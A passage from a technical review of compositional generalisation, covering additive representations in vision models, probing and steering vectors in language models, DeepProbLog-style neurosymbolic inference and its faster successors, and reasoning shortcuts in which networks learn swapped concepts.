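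The proof contains a small slip, because one of the 2n equations follows from the others. Adding any vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves every sum unchanged. This doesn't affect the result, because the sums for the missing cells don't change either, and the proof has already shown that the centred colour vectors add up to zero, which leaves only one solution.

Two combinations per value are enough in the theorem, which assumes additive features. The ResNets failed with exactly that many because they had to learn their features from the same few combinations, and they didn't learn additive ones. So the theorem guarantees learning from few combinations only for a system that already has good features, which might come from earlier training on more varied data.

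Uselis and colleagues tested the large pretrained models CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINO, which learned from images without labels. They solved the equations using two combinations per value and used the resulting vectors to classify new combinations. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset. CLIP was best at colours and the second version of DINO was best at shapes, but no model was perfect.

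### Whether success requires additive features

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, proves that under certain conditions a model that handles new combinations must have additive features. The proof assumes that each concept has two values, which a simple linear classifier learns to read from fixed features. The classifier must get every combination right and assign exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trains on. The features are then sums, and the directions for different concepts are at right angles to each other.

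The proof relies heavily on the assumption of identical probabilities, which the paper describes as an idealisation. The proof doesn't cover a model that always gives the right answer but is more confident after some training sets than others, so the word "requires" in the title is too strong for most real systems.

Real models have some of this additive structure. In CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a relative of CLIP), sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The models with the better fit were also more accurate on new combinations of concepts. An untrained network did badly on both measures, so the correlation isn't just due to having many dimensions. But better training might improve both for unrelated reasons.

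Even perfectly additive features would not be enough to represent scenes with several objects. If a scene's vector is just the sum of red, cube, blue and ball, then a red cube beside a blue ball has the same vector as a blue cube beside a red ball. Smolensky's role vectors solve this problem for "cats chase dogs". Uselis and colleagues set it aside in both papers, and their 2025 experiments use one object at a time.

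### Scaling the number of tasks

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) appears to contradict the first of these papers. It was originally titled, more bluntly, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

The artificial tasks are built from a library of M modules, each a table of network weights. A task selects up to K modules, multiplies each by a strength, and adds them to get the weights of a small network. A second network, the student, receives input numbers and a description of the task, and has to produce the same output as the small network. The number of possible tasks grows quickly, with over 900,000 ways to choose 6 modules from 32 even before counting the different strengths.

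The student was a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Redhardt and colleagues varied the sizes of the library and the student, the number of modules per task, and the share of tasks used for training. In some experiments they held out up to 99.9% of the tasks for testing. Students did better on unseen tasks when trained on more tasks, and the number they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks in the family. Bigger students also did better, given enough tasks, even though they have more room to memorise.

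A theorem suggests why a student might not memorise the tasks. A student can approximate every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows linearly with M, whereas memorising the tasks one by one takes exponentially many. The theorem establishes only that this compact solution exists, and Redhardt and colleagues leave open when ordinary training is guaranteed to find it.

One study found that scaling works only if the training tasks cover the task family well enough. Every module has to appear in at least one training task. The tasks also have to be connected, meaning that any training task can be reached from any other through a chain of training tasks in which each shares a module with the next.

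The additive formula shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose red and blue objects in training are always balls or cubes, while green and yellow ones are always cones or cylinders. Adding a vector to red and blue and subtracting it from ball and cube leaves the sum for every training combination unchanged, but changes the prediction for a red cone. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Redhardt and colleagues' tasks have the same problem, though they aren't built from simple sums. Two different libraries can produce identical training tasks if those tasks fall into separate groups.

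In the experiments, students did worse when the researchers left out a module, split the tasks into separate groups, or made some modules very rare. Making a few modules especially common did not hurt their performance.

The two papers disagree much less than their titles suggest. Redhardt and colleagues drew fresh inputs for each task throughout training, so they scaled the data by adding distinct tasks, which Uselis and colleagues call increasing diversity. In the main experiment where extra images did not help (k = 1), the red balls, blue cubes and green cones share no color or shape. This breaks the connection rule completely, so Redhardt and colleagues would also expect extra images not to help.

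The networks still differed greatly in how much variety they needed. The image networks became strongly additive only after seeing more than 75% of the combinations, while the students sometimes succeeded with less than 1%. Size may explain this, since most of the image experiments used grids of at most 14 by 14. Redhardt and colleagues found that the necessary share falls as a family grows, and the benefit of adding values to the image grids is consistent with this. The students' task was also easier in one way, because they received a complete description of each task, while an image network has to learn which features of the pixels count as colour and which as shape. Neither paper separates these explanations.

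All of this is hard to apply to ordinary training data. Redhardt and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full set of modules behind real data, so nobody can check whether a dataset covers them. A rough check suggests that coverage is poor in one collection of 400 million captioned images. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives occur with which nouns in its captions and found that most pairs never occur. Rare or missing pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

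Redhardt and colleagues also tried to read a task's modules from the student's internal activity with a linear decoder. This worked well in students that handled unseen tasks and less well in the others. Some of the failing students had received the list of modules in plain form and lost it in their deeper layers, so clean concepts at the input aren't enough for a student to handle unseen tasks. The researchers found a similar correlation in four image generators, which they asked for images such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The types of request that the generators handled well were mostly those whose parts the decoder could recover.

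### Reading a concept and steering with it

A decoder can recover a concept from a network even if the network doesn't use it. This matters especially for language models, where researchers often look for a concept as a direction among the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can read a direction by measuring how far the activations extend along it, or steer with it by adding it to the activations and watching how the output changes. A direction can work well for one of these and poorly for the other.

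In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help in reading concepts from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses those activations as a long list of features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable concept. If so, a classifier built from latents should hold up better on unfamiliar text than one built from raw activations.

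On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, classifiers built from latents often did worse than a simple standard method, logistic regression trained on the raw activations. Some of the tests were in another language, and others altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The researchers found a latent automatically described as "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 on English text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase by itself in 15 other languages. The latent was more active for the English phrase than for any of the others, and wasn't active at all for the French one.

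The description therefore overstated what the latent detected, which was closer to an English phrase than to a type of room. The classifier's training examples were all in English, and nothing in them indicated that the French phrase should count, so it had not exactly made a mistake. Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents had lowered the scores. Removing them improved the scores on two of the tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the scores had fallen when the text changed.

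Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared reading and steering in the same four language models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented seven relations between words, such as "opposite of" and "past tense of", in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language (usually French), and English multiple-choice questions.

The researchers wanted to find which attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a prompt, cause a model to apply a relation. They changed the examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed the relation, then copied in a head's activity from an intact prompt. If this made the right answer more likely, the head had a causal effect. The sum of the outputs of the heads with the strongest effects is called a function vector, which earlier researchers had often treated as the model's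 representation of the relation itself.

Heads that represent a relation in the same way everywhere were identified by checking whether their outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. Adding the outputs of these heads gives a concept vector. The two searches picked out almost entirely different heads, and in all four models their top fives had no heads in common.

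Function vectors from word pairs were also nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions about the same relation. So a vector represents something more like "opposites, in multiple-choice form" than "opposites" in general.

The steering tests show what this means in practice. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, then two of translation from English to French, then a new word. For "salty", the top choice of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four models, was the beginning of the French translation, at 49%, while "sweet" had only 2%. The researchers then added a vector for "opposite". The table shows which outputs gained most, in percentage points:

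| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | beginnings of French opposites: "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from the multiple-choice prompts led the model to output an opening bracket, because the answers in those prompts were letters in brackets. The concept vector led the model to favour "sweet" each time.

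The "salty" example makes the concept vectors look better than they were overall. Across all relations, they usually had a smaller effect than function vectors when the formats matched, though their effects were more consistent when the formats differed. The researchers also chose the concept heads for consistency across the same three formats they used in the steering tests, so it is unclear how well the vectors would work in a fourth.

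Concept vectors also did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They can strengthen a relation that is already competing with others in the model, but they can't introduce one. The heads behind the function vectors can introduce a relation, and they remained the important heads even when Opiełka and colleagues copied activity from one format into another.

This fits poorly with the idea that a model solves such problems by finding an abstract concept and applying it, since the most abstract representation of the relation isn't the one that most affects the answer. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, which apply it in the right format, or they might be a backup that has little effect in normal use. The copying experiments didn't pick out the concept heads, which fits the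 second explanation better, but the researchers didn't test how the two sets of heads interact.

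## Logic programs that take probabilities from neural networks

When a neural network feeds a logic program, the programmer decides what the concepts are. The input can affect the answer only through those concepts, so the system can't bypass them the way Opiełka and colleagues' language models seemed to. DeepProbLog, which researchers mainly at KU Leuven introduced in 2018, is a general programming language for building such systems. It extends ProbLog, an older language for reasoning about uncertain facts.

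### Possible worlds in ProbLog

A ProbLog program contains facts with probabilities, and rules for deriving other facts from them. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, use a burglar alarm as their example. With the lines rearranged and some names changed, the program is:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears(mary).
0.4::hears(john).

calls(X) :- rings, hears(X).
rings :- burglary.
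rings :- earthquake.
```

The number in front of a fact is its probability. The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". So an earthquake or a burglary sets off the alarm, and X calls if the alarm goes off and X hears it.

A possible world assigns true or false to each probabilistic fact. The alarm program has four such facts and therefore 16 worlds. The facts are independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts' truth values. For example, the world with a burglary but no earthquake, in which Mary hears the alarm and John doesn't, has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. The rules then determine everything else about that world, including that Mary calls.

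The probability of a query *q* is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds:

$$P(q) = \sum_{w\,:\,q \text{ holds in } w} P(w)$$

Whether John hears the alarm doesn't affect whether Mary calls, so only three facts matter. Mary calls if she hears the alarm and there is only an earthquake (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09), only a burglary (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04), or both (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01). The probability that she calls is the sum, 0.14.

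Adding the probabilities of the two causes and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.15, which is too high because it counts the world with both causes twice. Listing the worlds avoids this error, but *n* probabilistic facts have 2ⁿ worlds, as *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) explains. A practical system must avoid double counting without listing every world.

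### The neural predicate

In DeepProbLog, a network can supply the probabilities that a ProbLog programmer would have typed in. A program for adding two handwritten digits needs only two lines, adapted here from a short online overview, KU Leuven's *DeepProbLog*:

```
nn(reader,[X],D,[0..9]) :: digit(X,D).
total(A,B,S) :- digit(A,D1), digit(B,D2), S is D1+D2.
```

The first line is a neural predicate. For any image X, the network outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of the facts digit(X,0) to digit(X,9). Exactly one of these facts is true in each world, whereas a burglary and an earthquake can happen together. The second line is the rule for addition.

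Suppose the query is whether the digits in images A and B add up to 1. DeepProbLog first grounds the program by replacing the variables with actual images and numbers and dropping whatever can't affect the query. This leaves two possibilities: A is 0 and B is 1, or A is 1 and B is 0. The network supplies the digit probabilities for both images.

The system then compiles the grounded rules into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes. The alternatives under an "or" never overlap, which prevents double counting. The system evaluates the circuit upwards from the basic facts, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". Compilation is the slow part, but the circuit depends on the sum and not on the particular images, so 19 circuits cover every pair of single digits.

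Say the network gives image A a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.2 of being a 1, and gives image B 0.3 and 0.7. Writing *a* and *b* for these probabilities,

$$P(\text{sum}=1) = a_0 b_1 + a_1 b_0 = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

### How a label on the sum trains the digit classifier

If the training label for this pair is 1, the system should have given that sum a probability close to 1. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability it did give:

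$$L = -\ln P(\text{sum}=1) = -\ln 0.62 \approx 0.48$$

To reduce the loss, training needs to know how the probability of the sum changes with each output of the network:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial a_0} = b_1 = 0.7 \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial a_1} = b_0 = 0.3$$

It helps more to raise the probability that A is a 0, because B is probably a 1. DeepProbLog finds these gradients while it evaluates the circuit. Every node holds a probability and its gradient, and the system combines these pairs using the ordinary rules for differentiating sums and products. It never has to differentiate the addition of the digits. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the field's common misconceptions.

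Both gradients are positive, but the ten probabilities for an image can't all rise, because they have to add up to 1. The network enforces this by computing a score *z* for each digit and converting the scores to probabilities with a standard function called softmax. Working back through that function gives a simple result for each digit *k*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = a_k - P(A = k \mid \text{sum}=1)$$

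The last term is the posterior probability that A is *k*. For A = 0 it is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. The network gave 0.80, so training raises the score for 0 and lowers the score for 1. The scores for image B change about twice as much, because its probability of being a 1 was 0.70 and the posterior is again 0.90. Standard backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights.

So the label on the sum has the same effect as a tentative label on each digit. *EM-NeSy* (2026) explicitly computes the posterior over the digits and trains the network on it. Marra and colleagues note that if the posterior is exact, the gradient is the same as in the standard method.

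A sum of 0 can only come from two 0s, and a sum of 18 only from two 9s, so these sums label both digits. They make up about 2% of random pairs. A sum of 1 doesn't change an untrained network if it considers each image equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, because the posterior is then also even. Once the network can recognise a 0, a sum of 1 identifies the other image as a 1, and larger digits can be learned the same way. In practice, training uses all the sums at once, so the network doesn't learn the digits strictly in this order. Other tasks have no examples that determine the labels in this way, and a network may then learn wrong digits that still give the right answers.

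### Experiments with DeepProbLog

Manhaeve and colleagues compared the two-line program with a convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier, that chose directly among the 19 sums. Neither system saw a label for an individual digit. The team later repeated the comparison with different amounts of training data:

| Training pairs | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
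| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The rule for addition improves results by less than four percentage points when data is plentiful, but by much more when data is scarce, because DeepProbLog's network has to learn only ten digits while the other network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits. The figure for 300 training pairs is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

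The comparison is uneven because DeepProbLog was given the rule that the baseline had to learn. Part of DeepProbLog's advantage might also come from reading the two images separately. Manhaeve and colleagues checked this with a second baseline that applied the same image-processing layers to each image. It learned faster and more accurately than the first baseline but still did worse than DeepProbLog.

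Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on single digits, then changed only the rules and tested it on three-digit numbers. It did slightly worse than on single digits because there were more images to misread. The convolutional network couldn't take inputs of varying length. In the later experiments, a digit classifier trained on single-digit sums got 93.4% of two-digit sums right with no further training. DeepProbLog scored 95.2% when trained on 15,000 two-digit sums, and a convolutional network trained on the same sums scored 60.9%.

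A sum of two two-digit numbers has twice as many images as a sum of two digits, so squaring the accuracy on single-digit sums should roughly predict the result. This gives 94.5%, close to the 93.4% observed, so the longer problem lowered accuracy hardly more than the extra chances to misread an image would. Lake and Baroni's networks failed badly on longer outputs, but they had to learn how to handle length. Here the programmer specified how to handle it, and the network still read one image at a time, as in training.

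The probabilities in the program can be learned along with the network. Another experiment replaced some of the training labels with random sums and added a fact to the program, with an unknown probability, for whether a label was random. When 80% of the labels were random, the convolutional network scored 8.8%, ordinary DeepProbLog 46.4%, and the version with the extra fact 73.2%. That version also estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random. A programmer who suspects a particular fault in the data can therefore include that possibility in the program.

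### The cost of exact inference

Two numbers of up to two digits can add up to 99 in 100 ways, since the first can be anything from 0 to 99 and the second is then fixed. With numbers of up to three digits, there are 1,000 ways to get 999. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, estimate that sums of 15-digit numbers would require going through about 10¹⁵ possibilities for each query. They measured DeepProbLog's inference time and found that it rose about a hundredfold with each extra digit.

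The general problem, weighted model counting, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Compiling the problem into a circuit doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the circuit may be exponentially large.

But addition is not a hard case. Anyone who adds on paper works one column at a time. To get 99, the units must add up to 9, because two digits can't reach 19. Nothing carries, so the tens must add up to 9 too. There are ten ways to do each, and

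$$P(99) = P(\text{units sum to } 9) \times P(\text{tens sum to } 9)$$

so 20 products replace 100, and for 999, 30 replace 1,000.

When there may be a carry, the program has to keep track of its probability. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a sum of 135, which has 64 explanations. Either the units add up to 5 (6 ways) and the tens to 13 (6 ways), or the units add up to 15 (4 ways), a 1 carries, and the tens need only add up to 12 (7 ways). That makes 6 × 6 + 4 × 7 = 64 explanations, but the program only has to consider 6 + 6 + 4 + 7 = 23 pairs of digits. The work grows in proportion to the number of columns.

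DeepProbLog's program for adding longer numbers turns each list of images into a whole number and then adds the two numbers. This is a natural way to write it, but the program doesn't represent the columns of the sum separately. The amount of computation that exact inference needs therefore depends on the form of the rules as well as their meaning. Finding the proofs can also take a lot of computation. *DeepProofLog* (2025) points out that most work on speeding up these systems concentrates on the probability calculation and assumes that the proofs are easy to find.

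### Keeping only the best proofs

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a language that lets the programmer choose how much accuracy to give up for speed. Scallop attaches a tag to every fact, and the programmer chooses the kind of tag and how "and" and "or" combine tags. The fastest option takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", so the result isn't a probability. For the two images above, it gives a sum of 1 the value max(min(0.8, 0.7), min(0.2, 0.3)) = 0.7 instead of 0.62.

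A more accurate option keeps the *k* most probable proofs of each fact, where a proof is a set of basic facts that is enough to derive it. With *k* = 1, which Li and colleagues recommend for many applications, the system keeps "A is 0 and B is 1", discards the other proof, and computes a probability of 0.56. More importantly, the discarded proof has no effect on training, so the network learns as if A were definitely a 0.

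Keeping only the best proof does little harm when that proof is usually right. Early in training it usually isn't, because all the proofs are about equally probable. For a sum of 99, the system would keep one of a hundred explanations more or less at random. Van Krieken and colleagues similarly argue that the best proofs are hard to find when the network is uncertain, and that dropping the rest noticeably lowers performance.

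Li and colleagues' best demonstration is a small maze game modelled on PacMan. The player sees an image of a 5 × 5 grid and has to reach a flag without touching a ghost. The network classifies what is in each cell, and a short logic program finds a safe path. After 50 practice games, the hybrid won 99.4% of the time, while a purely neural player won 84.9% after 50,000. But the programmer had already divided the image into cells and defined a safe path, so the hybrid's network only had to learn to recognize what was in each cell. Because the path rule is recursive, it also works on larger grids.

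### Learning to approximate the inference

A-NeSI trains a second network to do the probability calculation. This network receives the digit probabilities and predicts the sum, one digit at a time. Training it requires no images, because A-NeSI can generate as many examples as it needs. For each example, it makes up a set of digit probabilities, draws digits from them, adds the digits, and trains the second network to predict the result. To train the digit classifier, A-NeSI passes the error in the sum back through the second network instead of through a circuit.

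The made-up probabilities were essential. For 15-digit numbers, there were only 2,000 training sums out of about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible. When van Krieken and colleagues trained the second network only on probabilities from those examples, its accuracy was 0.03%, compared with about 76% when they used the made-up ones.

Even a classifier that reads 99% of digits correctly will get all 30 right only 74% of the time. The remaining errors come from misread digits, not from inference. However, van Krieken and colleagues got this score by using the second network only in training, then adding the most probable digits with the ordinary rule at test time. When the second network predicted the sums itself, accuracy was between 55% and 62%.

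Nobody knows how wrong the method's approximation is on a given query, and the errors bias the training. When the system had to find the lowest-weight route across maps from the game Warcraft, it got 94.6% of 12 × 12 maps right but 17.1% of 30 × 30 ones. Van Krieken and colleagues attribute the drop to this bias.

The success with 15-digit numbers may also depend on being able to add them column by column. *CTSketch* (2025), which replaces the exact calculation with a compressed, approximate table of the program's results, includes a comparison on summing increasing numbers of single digits, where the total depends on every image at once. A-NeSI's accuracy fell from 93.5% on the smallest version of this task to about 1% on the largest.

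### Searching with guaranteed bounds

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, October 2026) fixes one variable at a time and checks after each step whether the answer is already settled, instead of building a full list of proofs or a circuit. The check has three possible results: every way of filling in the remaining variables gives the target, none does, or it is too early to tell. The search continues only in the last case. For example, if the target sum is 99 and the units digits are 3 and 4, the sum will end in 7, so the system can discard all 100 combinations of tens digits without examining them.

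The search can also stop early and still give bounds on the answer. In the earlier example, suppose it has examined the cases where A is a 0 but not those where A is a 1. The examined cases with a sum of 1 have a total probability of 0.56, and the unexamined cases have a total probability of 0.2, so the answer lies between 0.56 and 0.76. The exact answer is 0.62. Scallop with one proof also gives 0.56, but without an upper bound.

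Valentin and colleagues trained several systems on multi-digit addition under similar conditions. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average reasoning time for each training example:

| Digits per number | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early | DeepProbLog | Scallop, best *k* proofs | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.0% (0.03 s) | 91.2% (0.006 s) | 91.0% (0.48 s) | 82.6% (0.02 s) | 89.5% (0.02 s) |
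| 3 | 87.4% (0.48 s) | 86.4% (0.03 s) | timed out | 75.2% (0.95 s) | 77.1% (0.02 s) |
| 4 | 83.2% (6.1 s) | 82.7% (0.27 s) | timed out | timed out | 65.8% (0.03 s) |
| 8 | timed out | 72.3% (1.9 s) | timed out | timed out | 70.2% (0.03 s) |

Exact DPNL is about 16 times as fast as DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers, but its running time still grows 13- to 16-fold with each extra digit, so it can handle only slightly longer numbers before it also becomes too slow. Stopping early allows even longer numbers, although results at eight digits varied widely between runs (standard deviation 26 points).

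A-NeSI's low scores at three and four digits are mostly due to short training. Van Krieken and colleagues reported about 92% at four digits after much longer training, and Valentin and colleagues warn against interpreting the gap as a limit on the method. A-NeSI is the only system in the table whose time barely changes with the length of the numbers.

Exact inference may not matter much on a small problem. Valentin and colleagues also trained systems to identify plant species from photographs of leaves, using a decision tree over three features with 120 possible combinations. Exact DPNL got 80.8% right. REINFORCE, an old method that samples guesses and rewards the correct ones, got 79.6% in two thirds of the time. DeepProbLog got only 43.3%, although it computes the same probabilities as DPNL, so something else about the training must explain the difference.

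### Exact methods that exploit the structure of the problem

The fastest exact results come from systems that use a problem's structure, as the column method does. EM-NeSy uses belief propagation, which passes summaries of probabilities between neighbouring variables. This is exact for addition, where each column affects the next only through the carry, but approximate for Sudoku, where each cell belongs to a row, a column and a block, so the constraints form loops.

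*NeSyCat Torch* (2026) computes the distribution of a sum with convolution, a standard operation for adding independent random quantities. It scored 92.0% on four-digit numbers, just under the 92.3% that a 99% accurate digit reader would allow. *DeepStochLog* (2021), which writes the rules as a grammar whose choices have probabilities, scored slightly higher (92.7%) in van Krieken and colleagues' comparison. It saves time by reusing results but gives up ProbLog's possible-worlds semantics. Van Krieken and colleagues also ran out of memory when grounding its program for longer numbers.

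*Casper* (2026) adjusts a network's outputs so that they always satisfy the given constraints. On the task of adding up *n* digits, it reached *n* = 1,024, the largest problem any exact method has handled in these comparisons, while no other exact method in the comparison got beyond *n* = 2. The task is easier than these results suggest, because one can solve it exactly by going through the images in order and keeping a probability for each possible running total, of which there are never more than 9,217. The other systems failed because they didn't use this shortcut. Casper also did little for learning. Digit accuracy was about the same with or without it in training, and most of the improvement in the sums appeared even when the researchers added it only afterwards.

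Marra and colleagues describe KLay, which rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many nodes at once. A given circuit then runs faster, but it is no smaller and still has to be compiled.

### Where the rules come from

In every system so far, a person wrote the rules. Manhaeve and colleagues relaxed this slightly by giving DeepProbLog incomplete programs and training neural networks to fill the gaps. One was a sorting program that lacked only the rule for deciding whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system given the same kind of incomplete program, also did this after training on lists of two or three numbers, but its accuracy fell to 20.7% after training on lists of four because the longer computations made training too difficult.

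A program can instead leave most of the choices to neural networks. For short arithmetic problems in English, each containing three numbers, networks read the text and chose the order of the numbers, two operations, and whether to swap the intermediate result with the last number. Accuracy was 96% to 97%. There are six orders, four choices for each operation and two for the swap, so the programmer's sketch (the program with these choices left blank) allowed at most 192 formulas. A problem with four numbers would need a new sketch.

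A system has to search for rules that nobody has written down. Li and colleagues say that Datalog, the simple rule language on which Scallop is based, suits two established search methods: program synthesis, which looks for a program that fits given inputs and outputs, and inductive logic programming, which looks for logical rules that fit examples. Language models can now write such programs too. All of these searches need a starting vocabulary, and in DeepProbLog the programmer fixes it by declaring that an image has a digit and that the digit is one of ten.

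## Right answers from wrongly learned concepts

Declaring that an image shows one of ten digits gives a network ten names but doesn't specify which name belongs to which digit. If the network assigns the names wrongly but still gives the right answers in training, researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Emanuele Marconato, of the University of Trento, has led several studies of the problem.

### Relabelling the concepts

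Write *g* for the true concepts in an input, such as the two digits in a pair of images, and β for the rule that computes the answer from them. A trained network reports some concepts α(g), which ideally are just *g*. In the definition that Marconato and colleagues give in their survey, the relabelling α is a reasoning shortcut if it gets at least one combination of concepts wrong, the network is able to learn it, and

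$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

Suppose a network reads images of two bits, and training tells it only whether exactly one of them is on. It might learn the bits correctly. It might also learn both of them inverted, reporting 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1. Inverting both bits never changes whether they differ, so the inverted network makes no mistakes either. Now reuse its bits with the rule "both are on":

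| True bits | Reported bits | "Exactly one is on" | "Both are on" (truth) | "Both are on" (network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | yes | no |

The network is right in two of the four cases, and its perfect score on the first rule gave no warning of this.

The self-driving car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights has the same fault, which stays hidden as long as both mean "stop". Suppose an ambulance reuses the car's concepts but, in an emergency, has to stop only for pedestrians. Because the two concepts are swapped, the ambulance is again right in two cases out of four, when a pedestrian and a red light are both present and when neither is. It stops unnecessarily at a red light with no pedestrians, and it fails to stop for a pedestrian when the light isn't red.

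Training on every possible scene wouldn't have prevented the swap, since it gives the right answer in all of them. The swap also makes the car's explanations false, because the car reports a red light when it has stopped for a person. Even a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be worth little, because it would only cover whatever the network labels as a pedestrian.

### How many shortcuts there are, and why

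Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count the relabellings that fit. Let S_y be the set of concept combinations for which the rule gives the answer *y*. If the network sees the whole input at once, it can report any member of S_y in place of any other, so when training covers every combination the number of relabellings that fit is

$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|}$$

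In each task, one relabelling is correct and the rest are shortcuts. The two-bit task has two combinations for each answer, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 relabellings, 15 of them shortcuts. In the driving task, three of the four combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so there are 3³ × 1 = 27 relabellings. If the task is to say whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 relabellings.

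*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things that determine the number of shortcuts. The first is the rule. If C₁ and C₂ are bits, 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different answer for every combination and so allows no shortcuts, while "C₁ or C₂" allows many.

The second is which combinations appear in training. In the survey's example, the only two training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network can satisfy both by reading the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The network can satisfy 5 + 5 = 10 only by reading the 5 correctly. It must then read the 4 correctly to satisfy 4 + 5 = 9, the 3 to satisfy 5 + 3 = 8, and finally the 2 to satisfy 3 + 2 = 5.

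The loss also matters, because it can penalise more than wrong answers. For example, it can require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which is impossible if the network maps two different digits to the same concept.

The last factor is what the network can learn. If it processes each bit separately, its output for one bit can't depend on the other bit, and the number of shortcuts in the two-bit task falls from 15 to one, which inverts both bits.

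Systems can be much less likely to learn shortcuts when they read each input separately. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of system on sums of two digits, with all 100 combinations in the data. The systems were DeepProbLog; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for answers that conflict with the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. Among runs that fitted the data almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% learned a shortcut when one network read both digits together, and none did when the network read each digit separately. For the parity of three bits, the figures were 100% and 0%, but this result depends partly on using three bits. If the same network reads each bit separately and inverts them all, it gets the parity of three bits wrong but would still get the parity of two or four right.

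### When the answers determine the concepts

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. The counting formula shows that an unrestricted network's concepts are identifiable only if each answer comes from exactly one combination. This is rare because most rules have far fewer answers than combinations.

A restricted network can do better. According to the survey, Bortolotti and others proved in 2025 that if no wrong relabelling fits the training data, any system that fits those data perfectly has learned the true concepts. This isn't obvious, because a network can hedge between relabellings, for example by reporting a pedestrian with probability 0.5 and a red light otherwise. In probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, every hedge that fits perfectly is a mixture of definite relabellings that fit, so ruling out the definite ones rules out the hedges. Some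 systems based on degrees of truth lack this property. The theorem also assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that data are unlimited.

For limited data, the survey reports a result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) about systems that apply the same reader to each part of the input. Such a system can learn the concepts from answers alone if inputs made of one concept repeated give a different answer for each concept. Addition passes this test because two 0s add up to 0, two 1s to 2, and so on up to 18, which is why DeepProbLog could learn digits from sums alone. "Exactly one is on" fails because two 0s and two 1s both give "no". Even when a task passes, the concepts may be less accurate than the answers. With two images, the upper bound on the concept error rate shrinks only with the square root of the answer error rate, so a system that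 gets 1 answer in 10,000 wrong could still misread on the order of 1 digit in 100.

### What happens in training

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues next trained systems on sums of only some digit pairs. The systems always read the two digits separately. One training set contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. Another contained three pairs, for which the systems had to learn the sum, the product or both. The table gives F1 scores for answers and then for concepts. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

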